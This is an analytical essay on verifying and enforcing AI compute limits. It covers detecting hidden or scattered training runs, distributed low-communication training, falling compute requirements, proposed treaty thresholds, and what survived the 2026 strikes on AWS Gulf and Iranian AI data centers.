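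Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the same group's estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in huge data centers and the others can be traced through manufacturers' customer records. The remaining 1.5 percent would be about 750,000 of the roughly 50 million H100-equivalents that may exist at the end of 2026. These totals are much larger than Koopmanschap and Barten's range partly because they can include chips at many sites.

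All these estimates describe how much a government could hide, but not for how long. The time it would need can be estimated from xAI's Memphis site, where the company said in 2024 that it had set up its first 100,000 chips in 122 days, using an existing factory building. If a secret builder matched that and then trained a model for 90 days, the project would take about seven months. It would probably take longer, since the builder would have to buy everything without attracting attention. US analysts missed some centrifuge programs for decades, and a 225-megawatt site is very unlikely to stay hidden that long, but it would need to stay hidden for only about a year to produce a model.

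### What are the chips doing?

Inspectors who find a large data center must still work out what it is used for. Unlike nuclear material, chips are not radioactive, and training leaves no particles for inspectors to swab from the walls. From outside, a data center that trains a frontier model looks the same as one that runs models for customers, and its owner can switch between the two uses without moving any machines.

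A site's electricity use may show whether it is training an AI model. During ordinary training, all the chips compute at full power and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. A chatbot service has no steady rhythm, because requests arrive and finish at irregular times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) proposes looking for the rhythm with a meter on the site's main power supply, so that inspectors would not have to trust any equipment that the operator controls.

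The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or networks slow down, so Kimpson and colleagues adapted a tracking method from sonar. In five minutes it detected at least 96 percent of simulated training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. They also tried eight ways to disguise training, and the only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each step enormously. This hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87 percent of such runs. In small experiments, training this way also took about two to nearly four times as much compute to reach the same result.

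The evidence is limited because all the power data came from a simulation, and the researchers had to assume how much a chatbot service's power use would fluctuate. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. Developers now do a lot of training by having a model generate answers and rewarding the good ones. Generating answers is the same work as serving customers, so this kind of training may be harder to detect.

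Inspectors could learn more from the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 ways to monitor or restrict AI hardware by how close they are to working. Site visits are possible now, and cloud companies already keep detailed billing records. Verifying a chip's location looks feasible soon. A server at a known place would send the chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

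Proving what a chip has computed is much harder. One idea is a tamper-proof counter that records the number of operations. Another is for the chip to save digital fingerprints of the model's weights during training, so that inspectors can later repeat part of the run and check that the fingerprints match. A treaty would need these tools most, but they are also the least ready, and neither exists in a form that would withstand tampering by a hostile government. The paper cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

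Better tools would still leave a political problem. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. He explains in War on the Rocks that the same cluster may do permitted research, run commercial products, analyze intelligence and work for the military, so anything that reassures the other side about one of these jobs may reveal secrets about the rest. He compares this to the test-ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Only underground tests required inspections, and the treaty the two sides signed that year did not cover them.

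Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, agree that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political. They also complain that people who borrow nuclear ideas for AI confuse two kinds of inspection. In the first, the IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear program is really civilian. In the second, rivals under an arms control treaty check on each other by whatever methods they have agreed on. A power meter is cheap enough for either purpose, but a government must first allow it to be installed.

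The nuclear record suggests that monitoring works much better at declared sites than at secret ones. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found no known major failures in the mature systems for verifying US–Soviet missile treaties and nuclear tests. Before the 1990s, the IAEA's safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, although each of the weapon programs involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. An AI developer who wanted to exploit the same weakness might try to avoid using a large site.

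### Why scattered chips are slow

When developers train one model on many chips, they usually divide up the data, a method called data-parallel training. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, works through its own share of the data and calculates a small correction to every weight. Before the next step, the groups average their corrections and apply the average to every copy, so the copies stay identical.

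Each exchange involves one number for every weight. For a model with a trillion weights and 16 bits per number, that is 2 terabytes. Inside a data center, many links carry this data in parallel. If one copy of the model occupies 1,000 chips, each with its own 400-gigabit-per-second link, each chip sends only 2 gigabytes, which takes 0.04 seconds.

Two distant sites may have only one link between them. Sending 2 terabytes takes 160 seconds at 100 gigabits a second, and almost four and a half hours at 1 gigabit a second, the speed of a very good home connection. If the computing in each step takes ten seconds, a generous assumption, chips on the faster link would spend 94 percent of their time waiting.

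In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a way around this called DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication" training. The sites train separately for a while and compare results only occasionally:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each site trains on its own data for many steps without contacting the others, and ends up with slightly different weights, θ_r.
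3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved: Δ_r = θ − θ_r.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. Every site updates the original weights, θ_new = θ − α × (average of Δ_r), and starts the next round from θ_new.

The number α determines how far the weights move. If α is 1, the new weights are the average of the weights at all the sites. The original method also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which helps the model learn faster.

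With 100 local steps of ten seconds each, a round contains 1,000 seconds of computing. A 160-second exchange then leaves the chips busy 86 percent of the time instead of 6 percent. But the longer the sites train separately, the further their copies drift apart and the less useful the average becomes. At 1 gigabit a second, even 100 local steps would leave the chips idle 94 percent of the time.

A slow connection therefore requires compression as well. In *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each change's rounded value and 12 bits for its position. The participant kept a record of what it left out and added most of that to the next round. For a trillion weights, this would reduce each upload from 2 terabytes to about 27 gigabytes, which takes under four minutes to send at 1 gigabit a second. But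 each participant also has to download everyone else's changes, so the traffic grows with the number of participants.

This weakens the case for one proposed restriction on AI hardware, which would limit a chip's communication outside an approved group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. At just under that speed, one chip could send the compressed changes for the trillion-weight model in about half a minute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* accordingly reports doubts about the long-term value of such limits.

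### The largest scattered runs so far

Several groups have trained models this way over the internet. The compute figures below are based on the standard rule of thumb that training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word).

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 groups of 8 H100s | Chips computing 82% of the time |
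| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Up to 20 at a time, most with 8 of Nvidia's newer B200s | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 63% as efficient as a data center |

Lidin and colleagues describe Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it scored 67.1 percent, slightly better than the 65.6 percent scored by Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. It did somewhat worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests, but it used little more than half as much compute. The method does not guarantee a good model. Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model from 2025, used about 3 × 10^23 operations and scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, about the same as guessing.

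Covenant-72B may have needed better connections than its paper suggests. Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication per round, with download speeds limited to 500 megabits a second and upload speeds to 110. But each participant had to upload about 16 gigabits of compressed changes, and that alone would take more than two minutes at 110 megabits a second. The reported time fits connections about eight times faster, so perhaps the limits applied to each chip, or the paper should have said megabytes instead of megabits. A small business could still get connections that fast, though most homes could not.

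The example run is about a thousand times larger than Covenant-72B. The compute used in the largest internet training run grew about eightfold in roughly 15 months, from INTELLECT-1 to Covenant-72B. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the compute for frontier runs doubles about every six months, or nearly sixfold in the same period. At those rates, internet training would take decades to catch up, although two runs are hardly enough to establish a trend.

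However, the gap is due more to budgets than to technology. Covenant-72B used about 160 chips at a time because that was what its participants had, and those chips were busy nearly all the time. Nobody has shown whether the method works as well with a thousand times as much compute, though a government with 160,000 chips would be much better able to find out.

### A few linked data centers

A government or a large company would probably use a modest number of data centers and connect them with its own optical fibers, which can carry far more than 100 gigabits a second. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers, over links fast enough for ordinary training. Developers already split frontier runs over a few big sites, but a party trying to deny the technology needs to know whether the sites could be small enough to escape notice.

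To keep each site just under 10 megawatts, the builder of the 225-megawatt example would need 23 sites with about 7,000 chips each. That is only slightly more sites than Covenant-72B had participants. Each site would be much harder to recognize from above, and none would need an unusual grid connection.

But the builder would still have to buy 160,000 chips, for about $5 billion at $30,000 each, and customer records would be just as revealing as before. The builder would also have to keep 23 buildings secret instead of one. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of discovery, the chance of at least one being found would be 91 percent. Whoever found one could follow the fibers to look for the others. Within each site, the chips would still compute and pause together, so a power meter should still pick up the rhythm, though Kimpson and colleagues did not test this case.

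### Thousands of volunteers

DiLoCo is harder to run on volunteers' machines, because every participant needs enough memory to train a full copy of the model. Covenant-72B therefore required each participant to have at least eight B200s, a server that costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Gaming cards can't hold a model that size. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, splits the model so that each machine handles only some of its layers and passes the results over the internet to the next one. Pluralis Research used this method to train Pluralis-8B on 330 machines, which joined and left over 40 days.

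A run of 5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days would take nearly 3 million such machines, even if efficiency stayed at 63 percent. Recruiting them would be harder than buying 160,000 chips and could hardly be done in secret. Participants in the Covenant-72B training run coordinated through a public blockchain, and anyone could join, including a foreign intelligence agency.

An open project is harder to shut down than to find. At least 70 participants helped train the model Covenant-72B, and the organizers kept more of them active than they needed, so a newcomer quickly replaced anyone who dropped out. To guard against bad actors, the organizers used a program called a validator, which tested whether a contribution improved the model and rejected those that looked like copies of someone else's work. The project still depended on one American company, Cloudflare, because the participants exchanged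 all their updates through its storage service. Cloudflare could have interrupted the run by closing their accounts.

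## Does the amount of compute needed stay fixed?

With the methods of 2025, the example run of 5 × 10^26 operations takes about 160,000 H100s for 90 days. With better methods, a developer can train an equally capable model with less compute and therefore fewer chips. By contrast, a nuclear bomb still takes kilograms of fissile material because physics determines the critical mass, although better centrifuges have reduced the number of machines an enrichment plant needs. For AI, published rates of improvement imply that a given capability could need between 27 and 216,000 times less compute in three years.

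### Measuring algorithmic efficiency

If a new method reaches the same test score with half the compute, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on the MMLU exam. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calculates from such comparisons that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

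The best-known estimate uses a much longer record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next piece of text in standard collections. They started from a formula for the prediction error, L:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The other symbols are constants. They then treated better methods as equivalent to a larger model and more data, with the effect growing every year, and estimated the growth rate that best fit the results. The compute needed for a given error halved about every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a factor of 2.7 a year. Most people round this to 3. This estimate covers only pre-training,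 the initial run, and not later training such as practice on reasoning problems.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and harder tests. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They found k to be 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, a year.

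The value of k comes from only 12 models in three families. The Llama 2 family gives a factor of 4 a year, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50. If k is small, extra compute explains little of the improvement, so better methods must explain more.

The measured gain also depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an earlier finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold. An easier target would have made the gain look smaller, because early models could reach it just by using more compute. With a very hard target, almost all the improvement seems to come from better methods.

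### How fast followers catch up

A party that has been denied chips usually wants to reach a capability that somebody else already has. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors an international halt to frontier AI development, directly measured how fast the compute needed to catch up falls. He took a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks, found the first model in his data to reach each score, and then looked for later models that reached it with less compute. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and his weighted average was 57-fold, which he rounds to 60.

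One of his examples is a pair of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, did better on the benchmarks and used about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the training compute needed would fall by a factor of about 40 in a year. But the newer model writes much longer answers, so it costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

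The high average also depends on a few strange results. At one score, the compute requirement seemed to fall 30,000-fold a year, partly because xAI's Grok 3 reached it first using far more compute than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which followed about a week later. Methods had not improved that much in a week. Scher found that the rates usually stayed high when he removed single models. His overall estimate is that the requirement falls 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

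A commenter on Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the method unreliable because its results vary so widely and depend on choices that shouldn't matter much. The commenter also thought the rates were too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. Still, the commenter expected the compute needed to match a certain DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold over the following year, while Scher expected it to fall 20-fold. Both thought 3-fold a year was too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

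Work published in 2026 has not narrowed the range much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year but cites a 2024 study. In October, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still relied on the 8.4-month figure and a similar 2022 figure for image classifiers. A forum post revised in February, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of about 4 times a year. Ho's best guess, counting all stages of training, is now about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy," which is fair, but almost all of it suggests that the compute needed falls at least severalfold a year.

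### Learning from a stronger model

Followers can also save compute by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher." The teacher's answers are usually cleaner and more relevant than text from the web, so the student needs less training. Ho cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability with 3 percent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation mainly helps developers who are behind, because somebody must train the stronger model first.

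In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights to reason by rewarding correct answers to problems, and the model solved 47 percent of the problems in an American mathematics competition. DeepSeek then trained a model of the same size on answers from its much larger R1 model, and it solved about 73 percent. Less than two weeks later, a team led from Stanford trained an existing model of this size on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s and roughly doubled the model's score on the same competition. In both cases, the model trained on another model's answers had already gone through pre-training, which takes a lot of compute, so only the last stage took little.

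American companies say that Chinese rivals distill their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had done this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. These are claims by competitors, and they don't show how much compute the Chinese companies saved. Ho thinks distillation may help explain how DeepSeek got close to OpenAI's o1 within months.

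A company that sells a model to millions of people can close suspicious accounts, but it can't easily stop a rival from posing as some of its customers. Nuclear weapons pose no similar problem, because a state can't reduce the plutonium it needs by studying how another state's bomb behaves.

### From 160,000 chips to 160

If the compute requirement falls by a constant factor of r each year, a thousandfold fall takes log(1,000)/log(r) years. The example run, which needs 160,000 chips, would then need 160. It would take only a 22.5-fold fall for the run to fit in a single 10-megawatt site, roughly the size below which data centers become hard to recognize from above. The last column of the table shows how long that would take.

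| Fall in compute per year | Source of the rate | Time to halve | Time to fall a thousandfold | Time until one 10-megawatt site is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 7.6 months | 6.3 years | 2.8 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 4.6 months | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | 3.6 months | 3.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 3.0 months | 2.5 years | 1.1 years |
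| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 2.0 months | 1.7 years | 9 months |

At $30,000 each, 160 H100s cost about $5 million instead of $5 billion. They draw about 225 kilowatts, which ordinary air conditioners could cool. Satellite images would be almost useless for finding the site, and customer records would have to be nearly complete, since an order a thousandth the size of the original would be enough. The table assumes the same chips throughout, so better hardware would shorten all these times. It also assumes that the rate stays constant for years, which may not happen.

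### What happens to a fixed limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already drafted a similar ban on runs above a "Moratorium Threshold."

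Sixteen H100s can do about 5 × 10^22 operations in 90 days, which is already above the level at which monitoring starts. They would need about five years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24. The two limits are therefore reasonably consistent, as long as 10^24 operations are too few to train a dangerous model.

Better methods would gradually make it less safe to assume that a permitted training run can't produce a powerful model. The largest runs of 2025 used 500 times the compute limit. A developer could match those models with a permitted run after 5.7 years if the compute needed fell 3-fold a year, 3.5 years at 6-fold and 1.5 years at 60-fold. Some strong models are already close to the limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that training used about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Even at 3-fold a year, a permitted run could match either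 model within 18 months.

The treaty's members could lower the limits to keep up. If the compute needed falls 6-fold a year, then to hold capability constant for three years they would have to cut the limit from 10^24 to less than 5 × 10^21, below the level at which monitoring now starts. If they cut the limit on unmonitored chips in proportion, it would fall from 16 H100s to less than a tenth of one, and a single high-end gaming card would exceed it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says that controls on compute would probably stop being feasible at this point, when one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

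Fixed compute limits weaken over time, so the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes AI more capable. Barnett, a co-author of the proposal, argues that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need such restrictions. Inspectors could track the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly. But they could not take back a discovery once it was known, and monitoring human researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research themselves.

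The restrictions might also have to cover data as well as algorithms. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) tested model designs and public data sets from 2019 to 2025 and found that better data had contributed more than better designs. They warn against the naive conclusion that work on designs was unimportant. But if they are even partly right, a ban on better algorithms would leave a large source of progress untouched. Much of the work on data is ordinary filtering and cleaning, which would be hard to prohibit.

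### Would the requirement keep falling under a limit?

All these rates come from years in which developers were free to use increasing amounts of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the measured progress depended on that growth. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without the main improvements of the period and found that together they reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Allowing for improvements they did not test, they put the total gain at small scale at less than 100-fold.

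Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Ho reads their results as showing an advantage of about 6-fold at 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. They extrapolate this to 352-fold at 1.3 × 10^22, which they take as a typical size for notable models in 2023. Ho finds the argument plausible but points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

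If they are right, people with very few chips gain much less from new methods than the largest companies do. That is little reassurance about the proposed treaty, because its prohibition starts at nearly 80 times the size of the 2023 runs for which they estimate such big gains. 16 H100s could exceed one of those 2023 runs in a month. Their result matters more for the rate of future progress. Under a cap, developers would no longer get the extra savings that come with larger runs, so the compute requirement would probably fall more slowly than it has so far.

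A cap would also make new methods harder to find. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Researchers need big experiments to tell which ones still work at large scale, and some good ideas may look useless in small tests. Still, small experiments can reveal a lot. Gundlach and colleagues could see the transformer's growing advantage in runs of less than 10^18 operations, a ten-thousandth of the size at which the treaty's monitoring starts. But they knew what to look for, unlike somebody searching for the next such design.

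A third reason for doubt is that catching up late may be worth little. If a company in 2029 can train a model as good as the best of 2025 on 160 chips, it will have trouble finding customers while its competitors sell models four years more advanced. A government might likewise gain little military advantage from such a model. This argument supports chip controls meant to keep a rival behind, but it is weaker for controls meant to prevent capabilities that are dangerous in themselves. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would remain dangerous after better models existed, unless those models had also improved defenses against such weapons.

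The argument is much weaker if frontier work has stopped everywhere, because the best permitted models would stop improving. A secret project that improved its methods would catch up with them and then pass them, so being several years late would matter much less.

The other two objections still hold in a worldwide halt, and the one about research may become stronger, since governments would restrict experiments as well as large runs. Followers would also run out of new, stronger models to distill. Scher measured catch-up rates of 16 to 60 times a year while leading companies kept releasing better models, so those rates are probably too high for a long halt. If the halt reduced the rate to 1.5 times a year, it would be about 15 years before a permitted run could match the largest models of 2025, instead of 5.7 years at 3 times a year.

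## What survives when data centers are destroyed?

A developer that loses its data center may not have to train its model again, however much compute the training took. The model is a file, and the developer probably has another copy. Nobody has yet destroyed a frontier training cluster, but attacks wrecked data centers on both sides of the 2026 war with Iran, and most users who had kept copies elsewhere were able to carry on.

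### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Early on 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, nobody had used physical force against public cloud sites before. The drones damaged the buildings and cut off their power, and water from firefighting ruined more equipment.

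AWS divides each region into "availability zones," which have separate buildings and power supplies. Customers can keep copies of their data in several zones, so a fire in one does not stop their service. This works well against accidents, which rarely affect two zones at once, but an attacker can choose to hit several. The drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE. *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* (Goel, 2026) lists virtual servers, file storage and databases among the affected services. The failures also disrupted banking and payments.

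AWS told its customers to restore their backups in other regions. On 30 April it announced that repairs would take several months and suspended billing, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*. By then a second zone in Bahrain had failed, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS gave up on recovering data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that work continues on the other two UAE zones and that the next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027. AWS gave no date for fully restoring either region.

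Most customers of the damaged data centers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement in Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. This is the company's own account, and "most" could still leave many customers who did not recover. The permanent losses fell on customers who had kept their data in one place.

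These were general-purpose cloud sites, and Iran does not seem to have been trying to hold back anyone's AI research. Its Revolutionary Guard said it attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf and disrupt daily life. It thinks Iran very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces were using these buildings.

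Amazon's slow repairs are a poor guide to how quickly a frontier developer could recover, because Amazon could serve most of its customers from elsewhere and was rebuilding within range of further attacks. *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site and that UAE officials have hinted at putting future data centers underground. Iran put its enrichment plants underground, but a large AI data center has to get rid of far more heat.

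### Iran's national AI platform

On 6 April a strike hit a data center at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, Iran's best-known engineering university. The building housed the national AI platform, a government-backed service that let Iranian companies, ministries and universities use AI models on hardware inside the country. The Arabic newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed reports that 50 to 60 organizations had been using it directly. One to two million people used it indirectly, for example through messaging apps.

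Iran blamed the United States and Israel for the strike, but neither claimed responsibility, according to The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university*. Israel had said it would attack military infrastructure inside Iranian universities, which it claimed the army and the Revolutionary Guard were using (The New Arab, *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system*, 2026). A student newsletter at another university said the damaged parts of the Sharif campus had housed drone research.

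Sharif's president, Masoud Tajrishi, called the center's work entirely civilian when he showed reporters the ruins. According to the Iranian agency Mehr News, he said the center modeled air pollution and oil spills and provided computer services to banks and about 760 technology companies. He believes the attackers wanted to stop Iran's progress in AI. Nobody has published evidence that would settle whether the work was entirely civilian, and the same computers could have served both banks and drone designers. Amir Rashidi, a specialist in Iranian cybersecurity, told The New York Times that in a country like Iran "everything has a dual-use function."

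Hossein Asadi, who runs Sharif University's high-performance computing center, said the attack had destroyed all the equipment and cut off 8,000 users, Mehr News reported. But a student who worked at the AI center said most of the equipment was gone (Hearst, *How Iran's universities became a target of US-Israeli attacks*, 2026). An official estimate of $1.9 billion in damage covers 44 scientific centers, including Sharif (Press TV, *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers*, 2026).

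The platform's software survived because its operators had several backup copies. Emadeddin Fatemizadeh, who runs the government's AI development office, said the software would be running again within days, using computing power from private companies and serving existing projects first. Mehr News took his remarks from the presidency's science office. He gave no date for a return to full capacity, and an official in his position has reasons to make the recovery sound easy. But Iran already had a scheme for pooling scattered hardware. According to the state broadcaster IRIB News, the government registers Iranian owners of graphics processors and subsidizes technology companies that need them.

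Mohammad Reza Aref, Iran's first vice president, wrote after the strike that "Iran's knowledge is not embedded in concrete to be destroyed by bombs." He was right about the software, but the chips were in the building, and the platform's users lost their service.

The platform was also tiny by frontier standards. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed puts Iran's AI capacity at about 10 petaflops, or 10^16 operations a second. That is equivalent to about ten H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, though it might be closer to 150 if it refers to the higher precision common in scientific computing. The Korean news site iNews24 quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A service as small as Iran's can restart on borrowed chips, but a developer that lost 100,000 Blackwells could not borrow enough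 to replace them.

### What a developer can copy

A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on one large portable drive. Over a link of 100 gigabits a second, a copy reaches another city in under three minutes, so even a short warning of an attack might save it. A million lines of training code take up about 40 megabytes, and a research paper takes up a few. Training data is bulkier, but FineWeb, a public collection of about 15 trillion tokens of web text, takes up only 44 terabytes, which fits on three large hard drives.

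To continue a training run interrupted by an attack, the developer needs the latest weights, a higher-precision copy of them, and a record of how each weight has been changing. Together these take about 14 bytes per weight, or 14 terabytes for a trillion weights. Developers regularly save them in a file called a checkpoint because chips fail often. Meta's Llama 3 run, for instance, stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours.

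Sending a 14-terabyte checkpoint to another site at 100 gigabits a second takes about 19 minutes. A developer that did this every hour would lose its chips but usually little more than an hour of training, while one that kept every checkpoint in the same building could lose months of work. Developers have to make that choice before an attack, as Amazon's customers did.

A state can divide its fissile material among several sites, but it can't make backup copies. Replacing one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium destroyed in an attack takes another 5,360 SWU of enrichment, starting from natural uranium.

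Nuclear know-how is easier to preserve than nuclear facilities. Iraq still had its scientists after the Osirak bombing, and blueprints are as easy to copy as computer code. But a state that keeps all its engineers and designs still has to make the fissile material. An AI developer whose data centers are destroyed can keep both its know-how and its trained model, so it may have lost only the hardware.

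Every backup of a model's weights is another copy that someone could steal. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* advised developers to keep copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. Following this advice reduces the risk of theft but makes it easier for an attack to destroy every copy. Keeping two or three well-guarded copies far apart would be a reasonable compromise. A government could also store a copy abroad, as Estonia does with state data in its "data embassy". An enemy would then have to attack a third country to destroy that copy.

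### Models that anyone can download

Sometimes the developer doesn't need to make a backup because other people already have copies. Iran's platform offered more than 20 models, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek. The companies behind these models publish the weights, so people worldwide have the same files. The strike on Tehran could destroy the platform's own copies, but any Iranian company with a copy and enough chips could run the models again.

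Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the frontier by about three months on average. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, cited outside estimates of four to eight months. These estimates depend heavily on benchmarks, so the gap in practical use may be larger. The gap can also change quickly because only a few companies release open models near the frontier, and any of them could stop.

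A company that stops publishing its models can't take back those it has already released. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove the weights, but people who had downloaded them kept them and passed them on. A company can also change its license terms, but a government at war would probably ignore them.

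An attacker that destroyed all of a rival's data centers and private models would therefore set the rival back only as far as the latest open model. If the estimates above still hold, even a rival at the frontier would lose less than a year of progress in model quality, though it would also lose the chips to run its models. To set it back further, the attacker would have to stop other companies from publishing weights. Some of those companies might be in the attacker's own country, as Meta would be if the attacker were the United States.

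Having a model's weights is not enough to make the next one. An open-weight release usually leaves out the training data and much of the training code. The owner of a copy can adapt the model to new tasks with fairly little compute, but needs far more compute and much more knowledge to train a better one from scratch. A country that depended on open models would advance only when foreign companies released new ones.

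### Chips for one copy, and for a million

A finished bomb needs guards and some maintenance, but no further enrichment. Many designs use tritium, a form of hydrogen, half of which decays in about 12 years, so the owner has to replace a few grams occasionally. A model, by contrast, needs chips and electricity for every word it produces, so an attacker can still limit its use after training.

The number of chips needed for a single copy depends mostly on memory. Developers can save memory by rounding the weights to fewer bits. For a trillion weights and Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, the numbers are:

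| Bits per weight | Size of the model | H200s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 terabytes | 15 |
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 8 |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | 4 |

The chips must also hold intermediate results from every conversation in progress. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion weights. Its instructions listed 16 H200s as the smallest setup for running the 8-bit version on long texts. Sixteen H200s fill two servers and draw about 22 kilowatts, little enough for ordinary air conditioners to cool them. The two servers would cost about $1.8 million, even at the inflated prices in mainland China in October 2026.

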